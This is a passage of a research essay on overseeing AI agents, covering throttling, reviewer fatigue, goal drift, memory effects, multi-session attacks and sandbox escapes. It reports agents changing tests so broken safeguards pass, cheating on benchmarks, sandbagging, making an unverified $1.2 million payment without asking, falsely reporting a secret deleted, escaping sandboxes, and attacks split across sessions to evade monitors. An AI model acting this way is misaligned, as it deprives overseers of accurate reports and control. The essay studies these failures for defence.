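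A throttle also does little about a harm that takes only one action. In the example, the first harmful action that looks innocent gets through after an average of 1.7 hours at full speed and 9.3 hours with the throttle. If that action publishes a confidential file, the throttle delays publication by about seven and a half hours, which helps only if someone uses that time to discover what the agent is about to do.

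Harm can also accumulate through many small actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately assesses reversible threats, irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", which means deliberately doing slightly worse work across many tasks. An agent helping with safety research could do this by overlooking a few promising ideas a week. No single action would be bad enough for a reviewer to stop, however long they looked at it.

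Competition also makes it hard to keep an agent slow. The throttled agent takes five times as long to finish the same job, so a business that accepts the delay may lose customers to one that doesn't, and it would fare even worse against a criminal whose agent runs at full speed. Companies face a similar problem when they slow the development of new models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. Cotra wants companies to keep slowing development unilaterally where safety requires it, but thinks a lasting reduction in risk will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

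Competition is a weaker objection than the other two. Every precaution that takes time or money puts its user at some disadvantage, including the slow, careful training that might make a model better aligned. Throttling works just as well for a hospital or a tax office that can wait, even if competition can make it less common.

### What the extra time can buy

Defenders of throttling can answer that fewer harms per hour is a real benefit even if the number per action hardly changes, because people can repair damage only at a limited rate. Suppose the company's staff can find and undo one hidden harm every five hours, or 0.2 an hour. At full speed, hidden harms arrive at 0.59 an hour, so about nine remain unrepaired after a day and the backlog keeps growing. With the throttle, they arrive at 0.11 an hour and the staff can keep up.

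This reply holds only for damage that people can undo and that they notice before it spreads. It covers a missing backup if someone checks the backups every week, but never a leaked file. It is most convincing for accidents. When the agent at Anthropic deleted other people's computing jobs, the engineers who lost work had good reason to notice, and an hourly cap would have left them with far less to restore, whatever the agent's motives.

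A stronger claim for slowing is that it makes real inspection possible. The reviewer in the example had half a minute per action at both speeds, but a stricter throttle could allow ten minutes. The reviewer could then test a change on a copy of the system, look up the agent's reason for it or ask a colleague who knows the server. These checks would raise d, the chance of recognising harm, which the throttle in the example did not change. With actions spread over several days, an overseer might also notice a pattern that nobody would see if they all happened within an hour.

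That is the best argument for throttling, but it mainly supports inspection, with throttling as one way to give reviewers time. It doesn't justify slowing an agent whose actions nobody examines. It also fails when the reviewer lacks knowledge rather than time, as Leong's fast overseer would in the same situation.

Inspection can also lead to better alignment. Each harm a reviewer catches is evidence of what the agent tends to do, and developers can use it to correct the model's training or the instructions in the scaffold. In this way, slowing supports motivation selection, as Leong intended. But the improvement in alignment comes from the correction, which, like Google's penalty, can backfire.

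Throttling is useful because it helps contain accidents and gives inspectors time. But slowness alone makes an agent safe only if the agent is so slow that it accomplishes almost nothing, or if the harms it could cause are so visible and easy to undo that people would have dealt with most of them anyway.

### When weak models make the risk low

A model can also be safe for now because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. METR reached roughly this conclusion about Anthropic's models in October 2026.

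Anthropic's August report argues that misalignment in its models poses a low risk of catastrophe. It supports this with separate claims about what the models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether safeguards would stop them if they weren't. It says the models are unlikely to have serious abilities that testers have failed to detect. It also considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment affecting its behaviour everywhere without anyone knowing.

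Anthropic considers it likely that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a model that is misaligned in ways the company knows about, or only in certain situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" if the model is severely misaligned in all situations and nobody knows, which is the case where people have to rely on control without alignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had left out of the public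 version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model can't carry out a catastrophe, the risk is low even if the model isn't aligned and would want to cause one. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the combination to the office safe won't rob it, but their employer can't conclude from this that they are honest. A throttle offers the same sort of protection by deliberately limiting what an agent can accomplish in a given time. People can keep a throttle in place when a better model arrives, whereas the protection METR identified shrinks as models improve.

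Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning but ran no new tests on its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

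METR had good reasons to give alignment so little weight. Cotra writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence that it was aligned.

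Ability is easier to measure, but the evidence about it still partly depends on alignment. A model that deliberately does badly on a test will look weaker than it is, and the testers may then rely on a limit that doesn't exist. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and because abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.

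The limit is also unlikely to last. In November, with much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR examined the separate danger that models might automate AI research and speed it up dramatically. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. METR's main reason for calling the risk low could therefore disappear without anyone discovering a change in what the models are trying to do.

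## What happens when people review an agent's steps

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that affects anyone who supervises a machine. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with the rare failures. But people keep up their skills through routine work, so the more reliable the machine is, the less prepared they are when it fails. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for a year may suddenly have to work out what has gone wrong and take over.

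In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Within a single session, people who answer many approval prompts in a row stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Over months, developers who no longer write code may lose the ability to judge it. They add that tired users' quick approvals could also distort training by rewarding plans that are easy to skim.

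This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. It argues that developers should treat reviewers' needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. Much of the research it cites is about chatbots, essay writing or medicine, and only a few of the studies observed people supervising agents.

### What reviewers miss

The most detailed of those few is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10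 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket had only two.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still worrying, particularly because people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

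Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts, by setting limits and planning the work with it. The developers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite the interviews, mention developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Interviews can't measure how many errors these shortcuts let through.

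*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) later tested this more directly by giving 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made a check fail, or had a defect that passed every check the participant could see. People readily noticed the failed checks. They often missed the defects that passed, while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. The earlier throttling calculation used invented numbers and assumed that reviewers catch most obvious harms but few innocent-looking ones. This experiment suggests that the difference is real.

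None of these studies followed reviewers for months, so they support the claim about attention much better than the claim about lost skills. The closest evidence for lost skills that Mitchell and colleagues cite is an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. It's plausible that programmers lose skills in the same way, but nobody has shown this for people who oversee agents.

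### A reviewer who gets tired

Asking a person to review more of an agent's actions could make the agent less safe if the person's attention runs out. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* using 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three language-model reviewers then labelled the same actions, each told by Turan to judge as a cautious, a pragmatic or a strictly rule-following person would.

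Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often pairs of reviewers agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. It came to 0.52, which is usually called moderate. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed about 71% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were models with deliberately different instructions, this is only indirect evidence about people. It does illustrate why two sensible organisations might draw up different lists of risky actions.

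Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After n reviews, the chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further review until the chance reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system refers everything |
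|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, as the system refers more actions to a reviewer, safety first rises because fewer dangerous actions skip review, then falls because the reviewer is too tired to notice them. This rise and fall follows directly from the shape Turan chose for the fatigue curve, which was not based on observing real reviewers.

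Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has since provided something closer to a real fatigue curve. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and partway through each session the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these rates come from different people and don't track anyone as they tired, but the decline is in the direction Turan assumed.

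The real testers' catch rate was much lower than Turan assumed, though. The simulated reviewer starts out catching every dangerous action and never falls below 20%, while the testers started below 20%. If a system refers 20 actions to a person, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, a 17% catch rate means the person stops 1.4 of them on average. If it refers hundreds of actions, including all ten dangerous ones, and nearly all of the dangerous ones come after the 50th prompt, the person stops only about 0.5. Asking less often is better, as in Turan's model, but more than eight of the ten dangerous actions get through either way.

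The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary use. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, and that usually makes people more careful.

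### From approving to watching

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. The last column of this table applies the paper's five roles to the room in Leeds.

| Level | The person's role | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Searches for rooms and asks the agent to summarise a page |
| 2 | Collaborator | Checks access while the agent compares prices |
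| 3 | Consultant | Tells the agent what the group needs and comments on its choices |
| 4 | Approver | Decides whether the agent may pay the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log as the agent books the room |

In this scheme, the level is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be built to ask before every step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the features of agents in use, placed Claude Code from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode the user selects.

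Many people give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Anthropic's August article reports that 25% of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off. That month the company made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, so software now gives most of the approvals for new users on those plans.

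Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where checking each step is less practical. The true figures could be higher or lower, because Claude classified the actions one at a time and Anthropic can't see what its customers check later.

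### Inattention or well-placed trust

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts may be safe. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user still approves 99% of all prompts, almost as many as a user who approves everything without reading. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but its experiment tested their review more directly by measuring how often people refuse dangerous prompts.

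There is some evidence that users are paying attention. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this difference as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That probably explains part of the rise, but some of it may be automatic, because a user who approves every step rarely has anything to interrupt.

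Independent data also show users intervening in the agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of turns. They objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code they kept. These users were early adopters working on public projects and may be more careful than most.

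People who often object to an agent's steps can still miss danger. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were mostly steering it towards the result they wanted, and people can't object to a defect they don't notice. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways too, but frequent objections didn't keep the flaws out.

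Both explanations are partly right. Users are usually right to approve, because most prompts are for harmless commands and studying each one would waste time. But approving commands without studying them leaves users with little protection when a dangerous one appears. Even if a person reviews every action, with a 13.6% chance of recognising a harmful one, about 86% of harmful actions still go ahead.

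### Fewer questions and better answers

The simplest remedy is to ask the user to approve only actions with serious consequences. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review and undo the edits. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would need to decide on about eight of every 1,000 actions and could consider each one carefully.

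Someone or something still has to select those eight correctly, and a list of irreversible actions would miss reversible actions that do damage before anyone notices. Choosing better questions also doesn't make people better at answering them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

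In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a way to improve reviewers' answers. An AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman called this a leash, although the AI would enforce it on itself.

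Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. It would slow everything down, so there would be constant pressure to drop it. Schulman worried most that once regulators were involved, interest groups would lobby them to stop AIs from doing work they should be allowed to do. Schulman compared this to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

Another problem with the quiz is that the person learns about the decision from the system they are supposed to check. If the Leeds agent relied on an out-of-date note about wheelchairs, the organiser could learn its reasoning, answer every question correctly and still approve an unnecessary £90 expense. This risk seems real, given the participants who became more confident in wrong answers after seeing a clearer interface. The quiz would work better if someone else wrote the questions, or if the person had to find one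 piece of evidence that the agent hadn't supplied. As a related precaution, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

Schulman's proposal was mainly meant for a future in which AIs do roughly what people intend and people still want to make the important decisions. It is less suited to catching a misaligned agent, which might not ask. Even well-meaning agents may ask too rarely. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Anthropic reported a higher rate in its own data, where the agent asked more often on harder tasks.

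### Testing and resting the reviewers

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention, as the Australian guidance suggested. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of forbidden objects to X-rays of ordinary bags. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving people who review agents some proposals that are materially wrong, which the system blocks from taking effect even if someone approves them. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is operating at a higher level of autonomy than the company's policy states, and the approver has become what Feng, McDonald and Zhang call an observer.

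Such tests need many planted errors to be precise. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that were planted. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them.

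A reviewer who misses an error could take a break, retrain or hand over to someone else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend sharing long reviews among several people and moving staff between tasks, including periods of working without AI. Of these remedies, only regular practice without AI directly addresses Bainbridge's irony, because it preserves the skills that supervision alone doesn't use.

Resting reviewers helps less. If Anthropic's figures are typical, replacing a reviewer before the 50th prompt could keep the catch rate near 17% instead of letting it fall to 5%. A fresh reviewer would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

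## Controlled experiments on agents with memory and long tasks

To test whether memory or a long run makes an agent behave worse, researchers run the same model on the same task with one thing changed, such as the notes in its memory, and compare what it does. Studies of reviewers can't show this because they measure what people miss. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Their results mainly concern the premises that an agent can lose its goal, that memory changes its behavior after testing, and that individually acceptable steps can add up to harm.

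### Losing the goal in a long run

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in a simulated stock market. The agent managed a fictional fund and had a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited either that goal or the rival goal of maximising profit, so the researchers could tell from the trades which goal the agent was following. Their drift score is

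drift = (share of the budget invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run) − (the same share in the test run).

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

In one version, the agent kept receiving news that rival funds were doing better and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but was never told to change its goal. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

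Agents found it harder to return to their original goal after pursuing a subgoal. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially once the profit phase lasted 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after 64 steps of profit-seeking, with the hostile emails added, it kept most of its old high-emission stocks.

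Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they erased the record of that phase but left the portfolio as it was, longer phases no longer produced more drift. They think the model drifts because it tends to continue patterns in the text it reads, including its own earlier actions. They call the evidence for this only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

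The four models are now old, and a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found that most newer ones drifted much less. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 steps of the same pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, with a long subgoal phase before the handover, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. The others generally invested new money correctly but didn't sell what the earlier agent had bought.

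In another test, the researchers had agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the agents' standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An overseer who changes the goal partway through a task therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the new one, and may do better to restart it without the old history.

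These experiments support the premise that an agent can lose its goal, but in a strong model with a clear goal, the risk comes less from the length of the run than from what its record contains. That matters when companies use a cheap model for part of a job and a better one for the rest. However, the evidence comes from ten runs per test in a market with only two goals, and most models recovered much better when Menon and colleagues moved to a simulated emergency room.

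A low drift score in the emergency room experiment also doesn't necessarily mean good conduct. The agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and pressured to treat the sickest first, so an agent that scored perfectly had kept to a goal that many people would want it to question. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly found that coding agents broke their standing instructions more often when messages in their environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. This is still a problem for an overseer, because an attacker can write such messages too.

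### A permission remembered as a rule

The clearest evidence about memory is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. The experiment began with 20 harmless chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. The agent then received a simulated task that had much higher stakes and included a reason to check with the user first. A model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

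Each agent did the later tasks with no memory, with a transcript of the chore, or with its own note. The table shows how often each agent took the irreversible action without asking, averaged over 100 everyday tasks and 100 coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
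| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In one task, a user asked the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an account nobody had verified. Without a memory, Sonnet 4.6 stopped to ask in all ten runs. When its memory held a note from an earlier task, in which it had deleted old test results, it made the payment in all ten. GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions with notes than without them, though its rate without notes was already higher than Sonnet's.

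In another 100 tasks, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would have revealed the problem. Notes about not asking for confirmation also made Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skip this check much more often, although no user had told them to be less careful. A request to "prioritize speed here" had a similar effect.

Liang and colleagues separate two errors that can produce this. An agent can write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it can apply an accurate memory to situations it doesn't cover. When the agent's memory is a transcript of exactly what the user said, any harm from it must come from the second error. For Sonnet 4.6, that error alone raised the share of cases with unsafe actions from almost zero to a third. Writing notes usually made unsafe actions more common still. A judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction.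 One read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", with deletions as an example.

This strongly supports the premise that memory changes an agent's behavior after testing. A tester who gave Sonnet 4.6 an empty memory would have seen one unsafe action in 200, while a user who had once approved a small deletion would have seen 160 in 200. Nobody attacked the agent, changed its weights or gave it a bad goal.

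This also weakens the case for overseeing an agent by reading its memory. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest. An overseer who deleted only the sweeping notes would have removed little of the risk. The notes were in plain English, but their wording didn't predict what the agent would do with them. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend checking memories by testing how the agent behaves with them. They also suggest that a scaffold could ask the user to confirm before the agent does anything irreversible based on a remembered preference.

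### Repairs that hide a fault

In the same study, agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were out of date. The programs were correct, so the updates were legitimate. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 cases, where the test correctly failed because the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent couldn't edit the program, so the proper response was to leave the test failing and report the fault.

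In 77% of runs with its notes from the earlier sessions, Opus 4.7 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 12% of runs without a memory. With memory, the rate rose from 3% to 82% for Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 5% for Fable 5. The agents mostly kept the test but changed its expected answer to a wrong one. A reviewer would find every test present and passing. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed this kind of defect.

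More capable models aren't always safer in this setting. Liang and colleagues also used a public benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the legitimate repairs raised Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate by four percentage points and Opus 4.8's by 45, from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, barely changed.

Memories of a user's feelings also affected the models' judgment. After a user had asked for kindness following a loss or a failure, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After a user had complained about soft feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from roughly 1%. An agent that misjudges a user's work this often gives unreliable information to anyone supervising both the agent and the user.

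The researchers designed all these tasks to fall outside what the memory covered, so the percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. A real agent also selects from many memories and may not retrieve the relevant one. But comparing results with and without memory makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything else, which is rare in studies of agents.

### Two weeks of trying to break agents

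In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave up experimental control for realism. They had no comparison group, so the study was closer to a security test than to an experiment. They ran six agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, each with its own virtual machine, email account, chat access and memory files. The agents could install software and edit their own standing instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

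In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The agent could no longer use email, and its owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it.

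These cases support the premise that tools allow an agent's mistakes to have real effects. They also show that an agent can report those effects incorrectly, which makes the mistakes harder to correct. The first agent asked for approval before its most drastic step, but it asked someone who had no authority to approve it.

The study's evidence about loops is more mixed. A researcher told two agents to reply to each other, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens in that time, but nothing in the set-up would have made them stop. When asked to monitor a file, an agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was complete. However, the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently, and some of the scheduling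 software was faulty.

People misjudged the agents as well. Before the deliberate test, two agents were replying to each other while a user prompted them every few messages. One owner mistook the exchange for an endless loop and shut one of the agents down.

Shapira and colleagues state that they aimed to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Twenty researchers looking for weaknesses will find more than ordinary users would, and the paper also reports unsuccessful attempts. The study adds to the controlled experiments by showing that conversation alone produced these failures in agents with real inboxes and disks.

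### Warnings that fade between iterations

Suppose a safeguard blocks the agent in Leeds from paying a suspicious deposit on Monday, and the agent starts a new session on Tuesday. Most safeguards would also reset, losing the record of Monday's warning. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safeguard that works within each session can therefore fail across several sessions.

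Its formal model is a loop of N iterations. In each one, the agent finds work, carries it out, checks the result, saves something to memory and decides whether to continue. An attacker can plant requests where the agent looks for work. The ordinary safeguard examines one iteration at a time and then resets. The agent's memory carries over, so an attacker can make progress across iterations without the safeguard accumulating evidence against them.

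The paper first shows that if an attack spread over several iterations gives a monitor exactly the same information, with the same probabilities, as harmless work does, the monitor must raise the alarm equally often for both. To catch 90% of such attacks, it would have to interrupt at least 90% of the harmless runs. A more intelligent monitor wouldn't help, but further evidence might, such as a record of which requests the system had already rejected. This is a precise version of the premise that acceptable steps can add up to an attack. It holds only when the information is identical, and the paper doesn't claim that all its test attacks meet that condition.

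The second result concerns a safeguard that remembers warnings but lets them fade. Let r be the risk detected in the current iteration and R the running score. The score updates as

R = max(r, γ × previous R),

where γ is the fraction of an old warning that survives each iteration. The safeguard blocks risky actions while R is at or above a threshold. With γ at 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, a warning of 0.8 fades to 0.56 after one quiet iteration and to 0.39 after two, and the safeguard then lets the action through. The wait is the same whether the loop runs for ten iterations or ten thousand, so fading gives almost no protection in a long run.

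Wu and colleagues propose setting γ to 1 for good once the agent's work has broken a definite rule, such as reusing a request that the system had rejected. A vague suspicion can still fade. Their system, LoopHarness, also counts suspicious irreversible actions and stops the loop at a fixed budget. They prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ,

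where B is the budget, m is the most irreversible actions that one iteration allows, and δ is the lowest chance that a checker catches an iteration containing an unauthorised action that breaks no written rule. With B at 3, m at 2 and δ at 0.5, the limit is eight actions, however long the loop runs. The first part, B + m − 1, depends only on written rules and holds even if the checker is useless. The rest depends on δ, which nobody has measured for agents in use. If the checker catches only one such iteration in 100, the limit rises to 204.

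The researchers arranged 200 harmless benchmark tasks in runs of ten and altered the records around one task to create a violation. They used five types of violation, giving 1,000 attacked runs. Without the new system, 88.4% to 97.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which simpler safeguards were in place. With the system, 0.1% succeeded, and the agent still completed 96.9% of the corresponding harmless tasks.

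A separate comparison varied only how long the safeguard retained a warning. When it discarded the warning immediately, about 96% of attacks succeeded. When the warning faded over time, no attacks succeeded after one quiet iteration but 97% did after two, and the formula predicts the change at exactly that point. When the warning never faded, no attacks succeeded.

The result is more useful as a check of the theory than as a forecast. The researchers designed each type of violation to target one part of their own system, and a simpler safeguard had no access to the records that would have revealed the violation. They used one set of models and one run of each matrix. Their more ordinary attacks, which put suspicious content inside the task itself, succeeded far less often against the usual safeguards, in 2.9% of runs with five iterations and 6.2% of runs with either ten or twenty. Longer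 loops were therefore riskier, but the risk stopped growing after ten iterations. If every iteration had carried the same independent risk, the figure for twenty would have been about 11%.

A warning that never fades also has a drawback. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing one, and in a test with the permanent warning in force, the agent didn't complete the full list of tasks in a single run. Wu and colleagues conclude that a person with the right authority should be able to clear a specific warning, but that it should not expire on its own. Together with the results on memory, this suggests that permissions should lapse unless someone renews them, while warnings should last until someone lifts them. Agents and their safeguards currently tend to let permissions persist and warnings fade.

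### Better behaviour at full speed

None of these experiments slowed the agents, but the agents' behavior still varied greatly with the model, the wording of the goal and the contents of memory. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how Anthropic's own models differed when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which was released five months before Mythos 5.2.

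Mythos 5.2 escaped its sandbox less often in Anthropic's test, but not because it is a weaker model. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model is better at finding software vulnerabilities. When AISI asked a pre-release version to break out of a sandbox, it escaped unnoticed more often than earlier models had. Anthropic's test, by contrast, measured what a model does when it has an ordinary job and nobody has asked it to escape.

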